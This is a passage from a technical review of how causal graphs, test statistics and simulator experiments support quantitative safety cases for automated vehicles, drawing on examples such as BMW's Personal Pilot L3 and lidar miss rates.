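Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, warn that an analyst who models rain and friction independently could underestimate the risk, because rain both lowers friction and shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle. They describe the framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets drivers look away from the road until it prompts them to take over.

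The calculation needs the graph because the encounter rate comes from a fleet, the miss rate partly from a test track and the collision rate from a simulator, each with its own mix of rain, light and traffic. If the developer could record enough misses and collisions together, in the finished vehicle on the roads in question, the records would reflect the link between the two and the graph would be unnecessary.

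Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a general form for such claims. Whenever a set of assumptions A holds, the output of the learned component should satisfy a set of guarantees G, and the acceptance criterion AC is the lowest tolerable probability that it does:

P(G | A) ≥ AC.

For the pedestrian claim, A would include the limit on rain, and G would include the distance by which the detector must respond. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe how often each possible input occurs on the road, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. The "causal model" in Burton's title is a chain from flaws in the training data through wrong outputs to unsafe actions, and has no structural equations or interventions.

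### From crashes to missed frames

Vehicle-level claims are about crashes, while component tests count errors in images or lidar scans. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that published safety-case templates contained claims at both levels but no calculation to connect them. One template's sample claims were that the vehicle would have at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector would correctly identify traffic lights in 87% of images. Without a connecting calculation, a reader cannot tell whether 87% is accurate enough to meet the crash limit.

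The causal world model that Zou and colleagues propose would help trace hazards back to conditions, pass requirements down to components and refine those requirements by context. The braking formula shows how context could refine a requirement. At 50 km/h, with one second of delay, a vehicle needs about 26 m to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and about 38 m if the coefficient is 0.4. A requirement to detect pedestrians at 30 m would be adequate on the first road but too short on the second. Because rain reduces both friction and visibility, the requirement gets stricter just when it is harder for the detector to meet.

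Salay and colleagues supply the arithmetic for the link. For each hazard they multiply three bounds:

P(crash) ≤ P(scenario) × P(pattern of misses | scenario) × P(crash | pattern, scenario).

The argument also needs a claim that no other pattern of perception errors could cause a crash in that scenario. All these steps are deductive, so only the lowest-level claims are inferred from test data.

The worked example is a lidar detector in a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes ten scans, or frames, a second, and the tracking software drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row. Physics calculations and simulation indicate that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can be enough to cause a crash. For a crash to happen, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped vehicle in at least 14 of the roughly 55 frames of the approach.

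They tested the detector on recordings made in Karlsruhe, Germany, on clear summer days, and treated crowded scenes separately because they expected more misses there.

| Scene | Frames tested | Missed the car ahead | Upper bound at 99% confidence | Bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

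Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the bounds give about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume a junction every 500 m with a stopped car at each, so this amounts to one crash in 5,000 km. That rate is too high for any safety case, but it is pessimistic, since they also count every approach with 14 misses as a crash.

Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the total but contribute 89% of the bound, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their contribution is large because the sample has only 67 crowded frames. Without the confidence margins, the same formula gives one crash in about 850,000 km. If the sample had as many crowded frames as ordinary ones, and the miss rate stayed the same, the bound for crowded scenes would shrink by a factor of almost 800. A developer with a limited test budget could therefore tighten the bound by collecting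 more crowded frames.

The formula also assumes that each frame is an independent trial. Salay and colleagues themselves doubt this, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in a thousand had a shape that the detector never recognises, crashes with such cars alone would be ten times as frequent as the bound allows in total. Their argument contains no causal graph. A graph would be useful here because it would have an arrow from the car's shape to the result in every frame, which rules out the simple binomial formula. Raindrops that disturb each scan independently would not create this problem.

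### Safety measures as interventions

If the estimated risk is too high, the developer adds a safety measure and has to show that it works. The last of the four causal queries that Koopmann and colleagues define estimates how much a measure reduces the measured danger. They want each measure to target a known cause. A rule to stay at least 5 m from other road users would lower the average threat numbers for braking and steering, but it would not help a vehicle that slides on ice on an empty road, so the developer could not cite it in the safety case as protection against slippery roads. The rule would also keep the vehicle unnecessarily far from parked cars.

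Before designing a measure, the developer can calculate the most it could achieve. For a phenomenon such as heavy rain and a criticality metric φ, Koopmann and colleagues define

σ = 1 − E(φ | do(no phenomenon)) / E(φ).

In the toy model of heavy rain, σ is 0.14, so even a measure that cancelled every effect of heavy rain would prevent only 14% of the long braking distances.

Their example measure is the ODD limit described earlier, which rules out driving in heavy precipitation at freezing temperatures. They propose checking it by intervening in the model to set precipitation below 10 mm per hour or the temperature above freezing, and seeing whether low friction becomes rarer or less dangerous.

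This is arguably the wrong calculation for an ODD limit. The limit does not change the road temperature, but removes the wet, freezing hours from the vehicle's driving, together with whatever tends to accompany them, such as darkness or light traffic. The remaining risk is an ordinary conditional expectation, like the miss rate of the operator who drove only in high luminance. A speed limit for wet roads, by contrast, is an intervention on speed, so the developer does need the interventional figure.

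An ODD limit is still an intervention on whether the system drives at all, and people may react to it. Owners who wait for the freezing rain to stop may set off on the ice it left behind. If they drive themselves instead, the system's record improves, but the road may be no safer. Werling and colleagues mention that excluding bad conditions can also make the target stricter, because BMW requires the active system to lead to fewer injuries than human drivers would cause, and human drivers also crash less in a restricted ODD.

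### Combining sensors into a residual risk

Residual risk is what remains after all safety measures. To estimate it, BMW's engineers first give each hazard a share of the total risk they are willing to accept. In one of their examples, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The automated car meets this situation once in 50 hours and hits the obstacle unless it reacts, and one such collision in ten is fatal. If the share for this hazard is one fatal collision per billion hours, the system may fail in at most

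10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of these encounters. Demonstrating that directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, far more than anyone can stage on a test track.

The solution is redundancy. A camera, a lidar and a radar each feed a separate channel, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three channels request it. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), so that a sensor without a failure so far does not count as perfect. This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the obstacle is

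p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate. Knowing the design therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. That estimate is still 22 times the limit for the blocked lane. By the same formula, about 2,450 encounters without a miss by any sensor would be enough to meet the limit, compared with two million for the black box.

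The whole saving comes from assuming independence, which in a causal graph means that no condition has arrows to more than one sensor. The 1,000 encounters cannot confirm this assumption. Even if no two sensors missed the obstacle together in any of them, the data would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a joint miss rate above about 3 per 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues know of at least one shared weakness, since both radar and lidar sometimes fail to separate a stationary object from its background. They therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazard, train the channels on independent datasets and search for influences by experiment.

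A simulated example shows how much the design of such an experiment matters. The outcome is the distance at which a sensor detects the obstacle, and the possible influences are the obstacle's sideways offset, its angle, the speed of the automated car and rain. In one design, the testers change one factor at a time and leave the others at their low values. After 100 runs, they find effects of offset and speed. In the other design, they run all 16 combinations of factor values six times each, 96 runs in total, and also find an effect of the angle. The first design could not have revealed this effect with any number of repetitions, because it varied the angle only at low speed, where the angle has no effect in the formula that generated the data.

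The engineers then connect the selected factors in a Bayesian network for each hazard. They can fit the correlations directly where the fleet supplies joint data. Otherwise, Werling and colleagues advise making the dependencies explicit through causal relations, with arrows from cause to effect. A simulation draws random scenes from the network, calculates how the car responds and estimates the rate of injuries. A sensitivity analysis identifies where a better sensor or more data would help most.

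The direction of the arrows does not affect the estimate of residual risk under today's conditions, as long as the network reproduces the joint distribution of the variables. The direction matters when the developer wants to keep part of the network and change the rest, for example to deploy the system in a wetter country. The effect of rain on the lidar may carry over, but the correlation between rain and traffic density probably will not.

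### From assumptions to monitors

Some assumptions in a safety case can become false during a journey. Visibility may fall below the tested range, or confidence in a camera's output may drop. Zou argues that a vehicle has to detect such changes and determine how they affect safe operation, and the York model would support this kind of monitoring.

A causal graph suggests what to measure. Friction is hard to observe, but the vehicle can monitor its causes, such as temperature and water on the road, and its effects, such as wheel slip. The developer can then use the safety claim to work out how good the monitor has to be. In the pedestrian example, heavy rain accounts for 82% of the injuries. Suppose the vehicle stops driving itself whenever a monitor detects heavy rain. The claim allows 6 collisions in 100,000 encounters, and light rain accounts for 1.8 of them, so at most 4.2 of the 8 in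 heavy rain may remain. The monitor therefore has to recognise heavy rain in just under half of the encounters where it occurs. This is a modest requirement, but it assumes that the monitor does not fail in the same encounters as the detector, as it might if both used the same wet camera.

BMW's design monitors for extreme weather and component failures, and responds by prompting the driver to take over or by bringing the vehicle to a controlled stop. After release, the company compares data from the fleet with the model. If the two diverge, it can temporarily deactivate the system on certain stretches of road.

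### Carrying doubt into the claim

The confidence margins of Salay and colleagues allow for small samples but not for other weaknesses, such as wrong labels or test scenes that do not resemble the road. Burton and Herd give an example that also adjusts for doubts about the evidence. The adjustment lowers a detector's recall, the share of objects present that it finds, from a measured 99.5% to 98.76%, and the lower confidence bound falls below the target. The adjusted share of missed objects is 1.24%, about two and a half times the measured 0.5%.

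Some doubts are hard to quantify. A safety case can include these as defeaters, which are written reasons a claim might be false. Salay and colleagues describe an earlier template by Bloomfield and colleagues that emphasises defeaters. A defeater for the pedestrian claim might be that people in the rain carry umbrellas, but the dummies on the test track did not. The developer can then test dummies with umbrellas, narrow the claim, or leave the objection open for the assessor to judge.

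Doubt about the causal graph could enter the case in the same two ways. Every missing arrow is a possible defeater, and if someone has thought of a particular missing arrow, the developer can repeat the calculation with it included and report the worse result. In the pedestrian example, a graph that ignored the effect of rain on braking would give 0.8 injuries per 100 million hours, and a graph that included it would give 1.6.

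Nobody can repeat a calculation for an arrow that nobody has thought of. A general allowance for such errors turns out to be expensive. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the graph is right, and that a correct graph would imply a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁵. If the graph is wrong, the system might in the worst case fail every time. The overall bound is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

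a thousand times higher. To support BMW's example limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in this way, the developer would have to be sure of the graph to better than one in two million, and no expert could justify that much confidence.

Direct testing limits how high the failure rate can be if the graph is wrong. If tests of the whole system show that it fails in at most 1 encounter in 1,000, whatever the causes, the second term shrinks to 0.01 × 0.001 and the bound becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The developer therefore still needs to test the complete vehicle, even if the tests are far too few to prove the claim alone. The 99% is the least well-supported number in this calculation because there is no established way to measure confidence in a causal graph.

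### Proofs, standards and vehicles on the road

A proposal called "guaranteed safe AI" would make such arguments stricter. It requires a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The York model, which is meant to be machine-verifiable, could serve as such a world model. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports the York work.

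For the pedestrian claim, a verifier could confirm that the supporting claims imply the limit on injuries, and it would reject an argument that multiplies averages. It could not confirm that heavy rain raises the miss rate to 1 in 1,000 or that the graph includes every common cause. A proof holds only within the world model, so that model needs as much evidence as it would without a proof.

According to *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires developers to analyse the potential causes of every hazard above the lowest classes of severity and controllability. Koopmann and colleagues write that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 recommend established methods for this analysis, such as fault trees and system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions and their causes. A causal graph could contribute to the same analysis.

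The standards give less help with the numbers. Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 suggests breaking the acceptable risk for the vehicle down into performance targets for components but is vague about how, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 which suggests that a system like BMW's needs about as much real-world test driving as a current driver-assistance system. But a driver-assistance system can rely on an attentive driver to correct its mistakes. If the driver is allowed to look away and the amount of test driving stays the same, the safety argument needs more evidence from other sources.

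BMW's framework brings causal graphs close to regulatory practice, because it underpinned the approval of a production system and recommends drawing arrows from cause to effect when there is no joint data for a dependency. However, it uses the graphs to estimate risk and does not calculate interventions with Pearl's do-operator. Werling and colleagues also chose their examples for clarity, which made them somewhat less realistic, particularly in the numbers. An outside reader can follow the method but cannot check the graphs behind the approved car.

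## Checking the causal graph against recorded driving data

Recorded drives can show that a causal graph is wrong. If a graph includes all the common causes of its variables, any two variables with no arrow between them should be independent once certain other variables are known, and an analyst can test this in the recorded data.

### Testing one missing arrow

In the braking graph, rain affects friction and speed, and these two affect braking distance. Two pairs of variables have no arrow between them, so the graph implies two conditional independences. Friction and speed should be unrelated among drives with the same rain, and rain and braking distance should be unrelated among drives with the same friction and speed.

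To test the first independence, suppose an analyst takes 1,000 drives in rain, with invented numbers:

| Road surface | Drives | Slow drives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| Good grip | 600 | 330 | 55% |

If the graph is right, the two shares should differ only by chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.59 × 0.41 × (1/400 + 1/600)) = 3.2 percentage points,

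where 0.59 is the overall share of slow drives. The observed difference of 10 points is about three times as large, which would happen by chance about once in 600 tries. The analyst therefore rejects the independence.

The rejection has at least three possible explanations. Drivers may feel the wheels slip and slow down, which would require an arrow from friction to speed. The graph may lack a common cause, such as old cobbled streets, which are slippery and have slow traffic. Or the rain variable may be too coarse, because a downpour reduces friction and speed more than drizzle does, but both count as rain. In that case the arrows are right and the analyst only has to divide rain into finer classes.

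Failing to reject an independence is weak evidence for it when there is little data. With 100 drives and the same two shares, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in three, so the wrong graph would pass the test. The analyst also has to count drives rather than video frames, because ten frames from the same second contain little more information than one.

Comparing adjustment sets is another way to test the graph. In Neurohr's five-variable graph, adjusting for hour and density should give the same estimated effect of speed on hard braking as adjusting for match and density. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error, there is an error in the graph or the measurements. Koopmann and colleagues suggest this comparison for checking simulators, but it also works on recorded drives.

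### Different arrows, same data

Some wrong graphs pass every independence test, however many drives the analyst records. Two graphs imply the same independences if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unconnected causes, even if their other arrows point in different directions.

Suppose a fleet records the vehicle's speed and the detector's confidence in its output:

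| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 20% |
| Fast | 10% | 40% |

One engineer thinks the planner slows the car when the detector's confidence is low. Another thinks slow driving lowers the detector's confidence, because the detector estimates distance partly from how the view shifts as the car moves. Both causal graphs reproduce the table exactly, but they imply different results if a limiter held every vehicle to the slow speed. Confidence would be low in 40% of cases under the first graph, as it is now, and in 30/50 = 60% under the second.

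A third variable can sometimes show whether the detector's confidence influences speed or speed influences confidence. Suppose fog affects confidence but has no direct effect on speed. If confidence influences speed, fog and speed are related overall but unrelated among drives with the same confidence. If speed influences confidence, confidence is a collider, meaning a common effect of fog and speed, so the two are unrelated overall but related among drives with the same confidence. This test fails if the planner also reacts to fog directly. Switching the limiter on at random would settle the question even then.

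### Three indicators and a wrong graph

Koopmann and colleagues propose three measures of how well an expert's model matches reality, each of which is zero for a perfect match. They try them on an invented example in which season and climate region influence whether it rains heavily. The expert's graph wrongly shows season and the vehicle's speed as the influences instead.

The first indicator compares only how often heavy rain occurs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

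KL(P | Q) = Σ P · ln(P / Q).

Heavy rain has a probability of 33% both in reality and in the expert's model, so the wrong graph gets a perfect score of 0.

The second indicator applies the same formula to the joint distribution of several variables, here season, speed and rain. In the expert's model, it rains heavily on 40% of slow summer drives and 20% of fast ones. The true figure is 32% at both speeds. These differences and those in winter give a score of 0.0141. Even with a score this small, the data from about 300 recorded drives would typically be a hundred times more likely under the true model than under the expert's.

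The third indicator compares the strengths of the arrows in the model with those in reality. For each variable, the analyst calculates how much the distribution would change if the arrows leaving that variable were cut and its effects received random values instead. The differences between model and reality, combined over the variables, come to 0.0181. Koopmann and colleagues add this indicator because the second indicator measures only associations, and two models with the same associations may respond differently to interventions.

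The third indicator doesn't fully solve that problem, because it requires the analyst to fit the same graph to both the real data and the model's data. If the expert had reversed an arrow without changing the independences the graph implies, and had taken the probabilities from the real data, the two fits would agree and all three indicators would be zero. Both graphs for speed and detector confidence would therefore get perfect scores.

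How much an error matters also depends on the question. The expert's graph gives the correct effect of heavy rain on braking, but it implies that holding all vehicles to the slow speed would raise the frequency of heavy rain from 33% to 35%. A reviewer therefore has to check the part of the graph that the safety claim relies on, and a single score for the whole graph is of limited help.

Koopmann and colleagues present the indicators as guidance for experts and warn against using them to decide whether a model passes. The scores include errors from insufficient data, and the team leaves constructing statistical tests and setting their thresholds to future work. Their procedure also lets experts accept a graph despite unfavourable datasets if they judge those datasets insignificant. A broken sensor, for example, could justify this, but without a record of the reasons, experts could dismiss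 any dataset that contradicts their graph.

### Better than a shuffled graph

A large graph will fail some independence tests even if it is correct. Forty variables form 780 pairs, and each pair without an arrow provides a test. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty tests of true independences fails by chance. The proportion may be higher, because no general-purpose test of conditional independence keeps to its stated error rate for every kind of data.

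Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, therefore ask how many failures a graph of the same shape would have if its labels were in the wrong places. They shuffle the variable names, count the failures of each shuffled graph and calculate

p = share of shuffled graphs with as few failures as the original, or fewer.

The null hypothesis is that the graph does no better than one with randomly assigned names. If the p-value is below 0.05, that hypothesis is rejected and the graph is then called "corroborated (but not verified)".

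They also check whether the test could have counted against the graph. In the braking graph, the four variable names can be assigned to the nodes in 24 ways. Two of these, the original and the one that swaps friction and speed, imply the same independences. Even if the graph were perfect, 2/24 = 8% of the assignments would do as well on the test, so it cannot support the graph at the 5% level.

In simulations, the true graph's average p-value was low enough to pass, except for small graphs tested on only ten observations. A graph with randomly added, missing and reversed arrows failed reliably once it had 1.5 errors per true arrow. On three real datasets, half an error per arrow was enough. The accepted graph for one of these datasets, which describes the fuel consumption of 398 car models, fails half of its independence tests but still does much better than shuffled versions. This supports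 Eulig and colleagues' argument for comparing graphs with a baseline, but it also shows that a graph can pass despite many discrepancies.

Using too few shuffles can also make the result unstable. PyWhy's *Falsification of User-Given Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a guide to the open-source library DoWhy, twice tests a graph with one true arrow removed and one false arrow added. The graph fails 2 of 11 independence tests both times. In the first run, 3 of 20 shuffled graphs do at least as well, so the program rejects the graph. In the second run, none of the 20 do, so the graph passes. Several hundred shuffles would make the result much more stable.

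### Two hundred graphs with small p-values

Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use this test to check their graphs in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their tool, Causal-Fuzzer, runs Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator to find collisions. It derives a graph from each simulated drive, linking the positions of nearby vehicles to the car's actions and to collisions. The permutation test gave a mean p-value of 0.001 across 200 of these graphs. They conclude that the graphs accurately represent the causal structure in the data.

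The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the graphs fit their data better than shuffled versions do, not that each arrow is real or points the right way. The graphs also had an advantage because they were checked against the same simulated drives from which an algorithm, LiNGAM, derived them. Eulig and colleagues warn that only independences the algorithm did not already use can count as evidence for such a graph. LiNGAM also assumes continuous noise, while Tang and colleagues' variables are all yes-or-no, such as whether a vehicle is in a given area.

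Tang and colleagues report a second mean p-value of 0.001, from a conditional independence test, and also count it as support for the causal graph. The null hypothesis in such a test is ordinarily the independence that the graph implies, so a small p-value is evidence against the graph. If they ran the test that way, the result means the opposite of what they concluded.

Their last checks concern the estimated effects. Adding a random common cause or leaving out part of the data barely changed the estimates, which suggests that the calculation is stable. But the random variable has no real connection to the traffic or the car, so adding it provides no evidence about hidden causes that are connected to them.

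These weaknesses may not matter much for Causal-Fuzzer's purpose. The tool found 98 violations on average, compared with 42 for the best competing method and 53 when random changes replaced those guided by the graph. A wrong arrow in the graph wastes some simulation time but doesn't invalidate the collisions the tool finds in the simulator. In a safety case, the same checks would be too weak, because a wrong arrow could make a dangerous vehicle look safe.

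### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

None of these tests can rule out a hidden confounder. Some graphs with hidden variables do have testable consequences, and *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for listing them. The Python library causal-falsify checks for signs of hidden confounding in data from several environments, which for a fleet could be several cities. Its tests check the absence of hidden confounding jointly with another assumption, so a rejection may mean only that the other assumption is false.

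A developer who cannot rule out a hidden cause can still calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn the safety conclusion. Suppose a software update makes vehicles slow down earlier on wet roads. The safety case relies on the update cutting skids by at least 20%, so the ratio of skids with the update to skids without it must be at most 0.8. After adjustment for the measured confounders, the fleet's records give a ratio of 0.6. But owners who install updates promptly may also replace worn tyres sooner, and nobody has recorded the state of the tyres.

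Let a be the factor by which the hidden cause is more common in one group than in the other, and b the factor by which it multiplies the outcome. It can then distort the measured ratio by at most

B = ab / (a + b − 1).

To move the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8, the distortion must be 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. If a and b are equal, solving for them gives

a = b = B + √(B(B − 1)) = 1.33 + √(1.33 × 0.33) = 2.0.

Worn tyres would therefore have to be at least twice as common without the update and would have to at least double the rate of skids. This factor of two is an E-value, a measure widely used in medical research. Medical researchers usually calculate how much confounding would remove an effect completely, as in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), where an observed ratio of 1.3 has an E-value of 1.92. Here the safety claim fails at 2.0, although the update's effect would not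 disappear completely until 2.7.

Sampling error lowers the figure further. If the upper confidence limit of the ratio is 0.72, using it in place of 0.6 means the hidden cause needs strengths of only 1.46. Repeated exposure can also lower the figure. In an example from *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026), confounding at a single time has to reach 2.41 to make a result non-significant, but 1.77 is enough if it acts at two times. A vehicle's planner chooses its speed repeatedly, and the same hidden cause may influence every choice.

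*Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) points out that the single number also depends on giving both associations the same strength. A cause only 1.5 times as common in one group could also overturn the claim if it made skids 4 times as frequent. The strengths have to cover all unmeasured causes combined, so several weak ones may be enough to overturn it.

A value of 2.0 is reassuring only if hidden causes are usually weaker than that. In Gansch and colleagues' invented perception example, dense traffic multiplies misses by almost 10, so a hidden cause with strengths of 2 would not be unusual there. The developer can also compare 2.0 with the strengths of the confounders it has measured.

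*Real Effect or Bias?* (2023) recommends going further when researchers suspect a particular confounder and have some information about it, by working out whether adjusting for it would change the conclusion. Suppose a garage survey finds worn tyres on 60% of vehicles without the update and 30% of those with it, and worn tyres double the rate of skids. The tyres alone would then produce a ratio of

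(0.7 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2) = 1.3 / 1.6 = 0.81.

Dividing the measured 0.6 by 0.81 gives 0.74, so the claim still holds. The survey costs far less than a second fleet study and directly answers the objection about tyres.

A finding of no effect needs the same analysis. If a detector misses equally many objects in fog and in clear air, a hidden cause with strengths of 2 could mask a fog-related increase in misses of up to a third. Thinner traffic in fog is an obvious candidate for such a cause.

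### When experts disagree about an arrow

Measured confounders can also cause problems if experts disagree about where they belong in the graph. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often such judgements differ. Human reviewers checked 3,189 causal graphs that a language model had drawn for recorded driving scenes, and changed 46% of them. Of their edits, 90% concerned an object's causal status, meaning whether it was affecting the car, could soon affect it, or was irrelevant.

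By the definition used for these labels, an object affects the car if removing it would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. Nobody can remove a pedestrian from a drive that has already happened, so each label is a judgement. The 46% measures disagreement between people and a model, and two human experts might agree more often. The graphs also describe single scenes, whereas a safety case needs relations that hold across scenes.

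When two vehicles brake at the same moment for no visible reason, Chembu and colleagues connect them in the graph with a double-headed arrow and name the suspected hidden cause, such as an unseen hazard ahead. A developer could do the same for the tyres in the skid example, so that a reviewer can see the suspicion in the graph.

For a disputed arrow, the developer can ask each expert for a position and a reason before the experts discuss it, then calculate the safety result with and without the arrow. In the pedestrian example, adding the arrow from rain to braking raised the result from 0.8 to 1.6, against a limit of 1. If four out of five experts would leave the arrow out, an average weighted by their positions gives 0.96. The claim then appears to hold, even though it fails if the fifth expert is right. The developer should therefore report both results and the reasons for each.

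Five disputed arrows give 32 possible graphs, which a program can work through quickly. If the experts disagree only about whether an arrow exists, drawing it is usually the safer default, as in Drenkow and colleagues' experiment. There is no such default when they disagree about an arrow's direction. In the example of speed and detector confidence, the analyst should adjust for confidence if it affects speed, but must not if speed affects confidence.

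### What a reviewer can reasonably ask for

A reviewer can ask the developer to list the independences each safety claim relies on before looking at the data, and then test them on drives that weren't used to build the graph. For example, Adee's arrows from traffic density came from searching a set of test drives, so confirming them requires different drives.

For each independence the graph implies, a confidence interval is more useful than a p-value. To show that the share of slow drives differs by no more than about 2 percentage points between slippery and grippy roads, the developer needs around 4,600 rainy drives on each type of road. An interval from −15 to +15 points would also count as "no significant difference", but it would give almost no evidence about whether the graph is right to omit the arrow.

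When the recorded data don't determine which way an arrow in the causal graph points, its direction needs some other justification. For an automated vehicle this is often easy to find, because engineers can inspect the software. For example, they can check whether the planner receives the detector's confidence as an input. If it doesn't, the planner cannot be responding to that number, although the planner's output and the confidence may still both depend on something else, such as the camera image. Human drivers have no code to inspect, so the reviewer should expect weaker justifications for arrows that involve their behavior.

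The reviewer can ask for the hidden-cause calculation at the limit the safety claim has to meet, and for a list of all datasets the experts set aside, with reasons. It would be unreasonable to demand a graph that passes every independence test, or proof that no hidden cause exists. If two graphs fit the records equally well but the safety claim holds in only one, the reviewer should ask for an experiment, because more driving of the same kind will not show which graph is right.

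## Evidence from interventions in simulators and on test tracks

Two causal graphs can fit the same recorded drives but imply different effects of changing a condition. A tester can decide between them by changing that condition, which is easy in a driving simulator. The tester runs a scene in dry weather, then again in rain with everything else unchanged. Repeating this a thousand times takes computing time but puts no one in danger.

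A simulator is itself a causal model. Its program computes each quantity from others, with random numbers for the noise, as an SCM does, so any effect a tester measures in it is an effect in that model. Suppose a developer's graph has arrows from rain to friction and from friction to braking distance, and a programmer builds both into the simulator. Switching on the rain will then lengthen braking distances by the amount the programmer chose, so citing this result as support for the graph would be circular.

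Testing a causal graph in a simulator is not circular where the simulator runs software that was not derived from the graph. The object detector and the planner can be the same programs as in the vehicle, and no engineer decided how often the detector would miss a cyclist at dusk. The experiment therefore measures how the detector responds to the simulated dusk, although the simulation of dusk is still an assumption.

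### Three conditions at one junction

Neurohr used the CARLA simulator to estimate the effects of three possible triggering conditions at a three-arm urban junction. The automated car goes straight on at a target speed between 25 and 60 km/h. A cyclist turns left in front of it, ignoring its right of way, and up to seven parked cars may hide the cyclist. The car detects objects with a front camera and a trained network. Neurohr randomly sampled 900 combinations of speeds, positions, parked cars and weather, simulated them, and fitted a causal graph to the results. The criticality metric is the deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision.

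| Condition and reference | Change in required deceleration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Low light, compared with bright | +0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| View blocked by a stationary object, compared with clear | +2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Heavy rain, compared with light | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

The difference and the ratio together imply that blocking the view raises the required deceleration from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². A vehicle can brake this hard on a dry road, but not at a friction coefficient of 0.4, which limits deceleration to 3.9 m/s².

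The rain had no effect because CARLA does not implement one. Neurohr concludes that the driving system fails in the simulation and that the simulation itself is inadequate for precipitation. A developer unaware of this gap could have read the third row as evidence that the car copes well with rain. Before any such study, it is therefore worth checking that the simulator has some mechanism for every arrow in the causal graph. Koopmann and colleagues use graphs in this way to write requirements for simulators. In their example, a simulator may lack black ice altogether, or include it but ignore it when computing friction.

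To avoid the circularity, they also recommend that the analyst build and check the graph with data from real roads before using a simulator to find out how well a safety measure works. Neurohr puts it more bluntly in the slides: "Real knowledge can not be gained from a simulation." That seems too strong for the detector's reaction to low light, which nobody knew before the simulator runs, but it is true of the rain.

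### Choosing tests with a learned graph

A single simulated test can take several minutes, so testers want to run the ones most likely to reveal a fault. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) presented CART, an early tool for choosing them. CART learns a causal graph from an initial set of tests, with inputs such as weather, road type and target speed, and outputs such as the distance to other vehicles. It then uses the resulting causal model to predict what would happen under do(input = value) in many hypothetical tests, and runs only the most promising ones.

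CART was tested on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The experiments took 4,457 tests and 676 hours of computing in total. In each of 20 repetitions, each method had two hours to make the car violate as many of six safety requirements as possible. Starting from 100 earlier tests, CART typically found violations of three requirements, while the other methods found violations of two. In a second experiment, which counted every violation, CART found 13.7 on average, compared with 9.5 for the best competitor and 5.3 for random testing. With only 39 earlier tests to learn from, it found violations of no more requirements than the other methods did. No method made the car come too close to a pedestrian, but this result depends as much on the tests as on the car.

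It is less clear that causal reasoning explains the advantage. When a tester chooses the inputs independently, nothing confounds them, so setting an input and observing it give the same answer. Giamattei and colleagues give road type as an example of a confounder because it influences both the target speed and the distance from the lane centre. But the tester sets both road type and target speed, and could remove the link between them by choosing them independently.

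CART's predictions may also be less accurate than reported. After CART was trained on 50 tests, its reported error was 5 to 6%, compared with 15% for a rival's machine-learning models. The published error formula divides an average by a sum over 50 tests. If the team computed the error that way, a reported 5% corresponds to about 35% of a typical predicted value. The rival's models were slightly better at ranking the tests by danger.

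The simulator is most clearly useful after the search, for testing suspected causes of failure. Nine of ten scenarios in which the car got too close to another vehicle included a two-wheeler, and Giamattei and colleagues suggest that the detector may recognise two-wheelers poorly. A tester can check this by deleting the two-wheeler from each of these scenarios and rerunning it.

### Causes that the simulator doesn't record

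Even in a simulator, testers don't control everything. CARLA moves its pedestrians at random, fails to place one if the starting point is occupied, and by default doesn't record how many it placed. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, therefore treat its output like data from the road. They draw a graph of how the system should behave, derive the expected effects from it, and estimate the actual effects from ordinary runs. A graph learned from the runs, as in CART, would not serve this purpose because it would include any software faults as intended behaviour.

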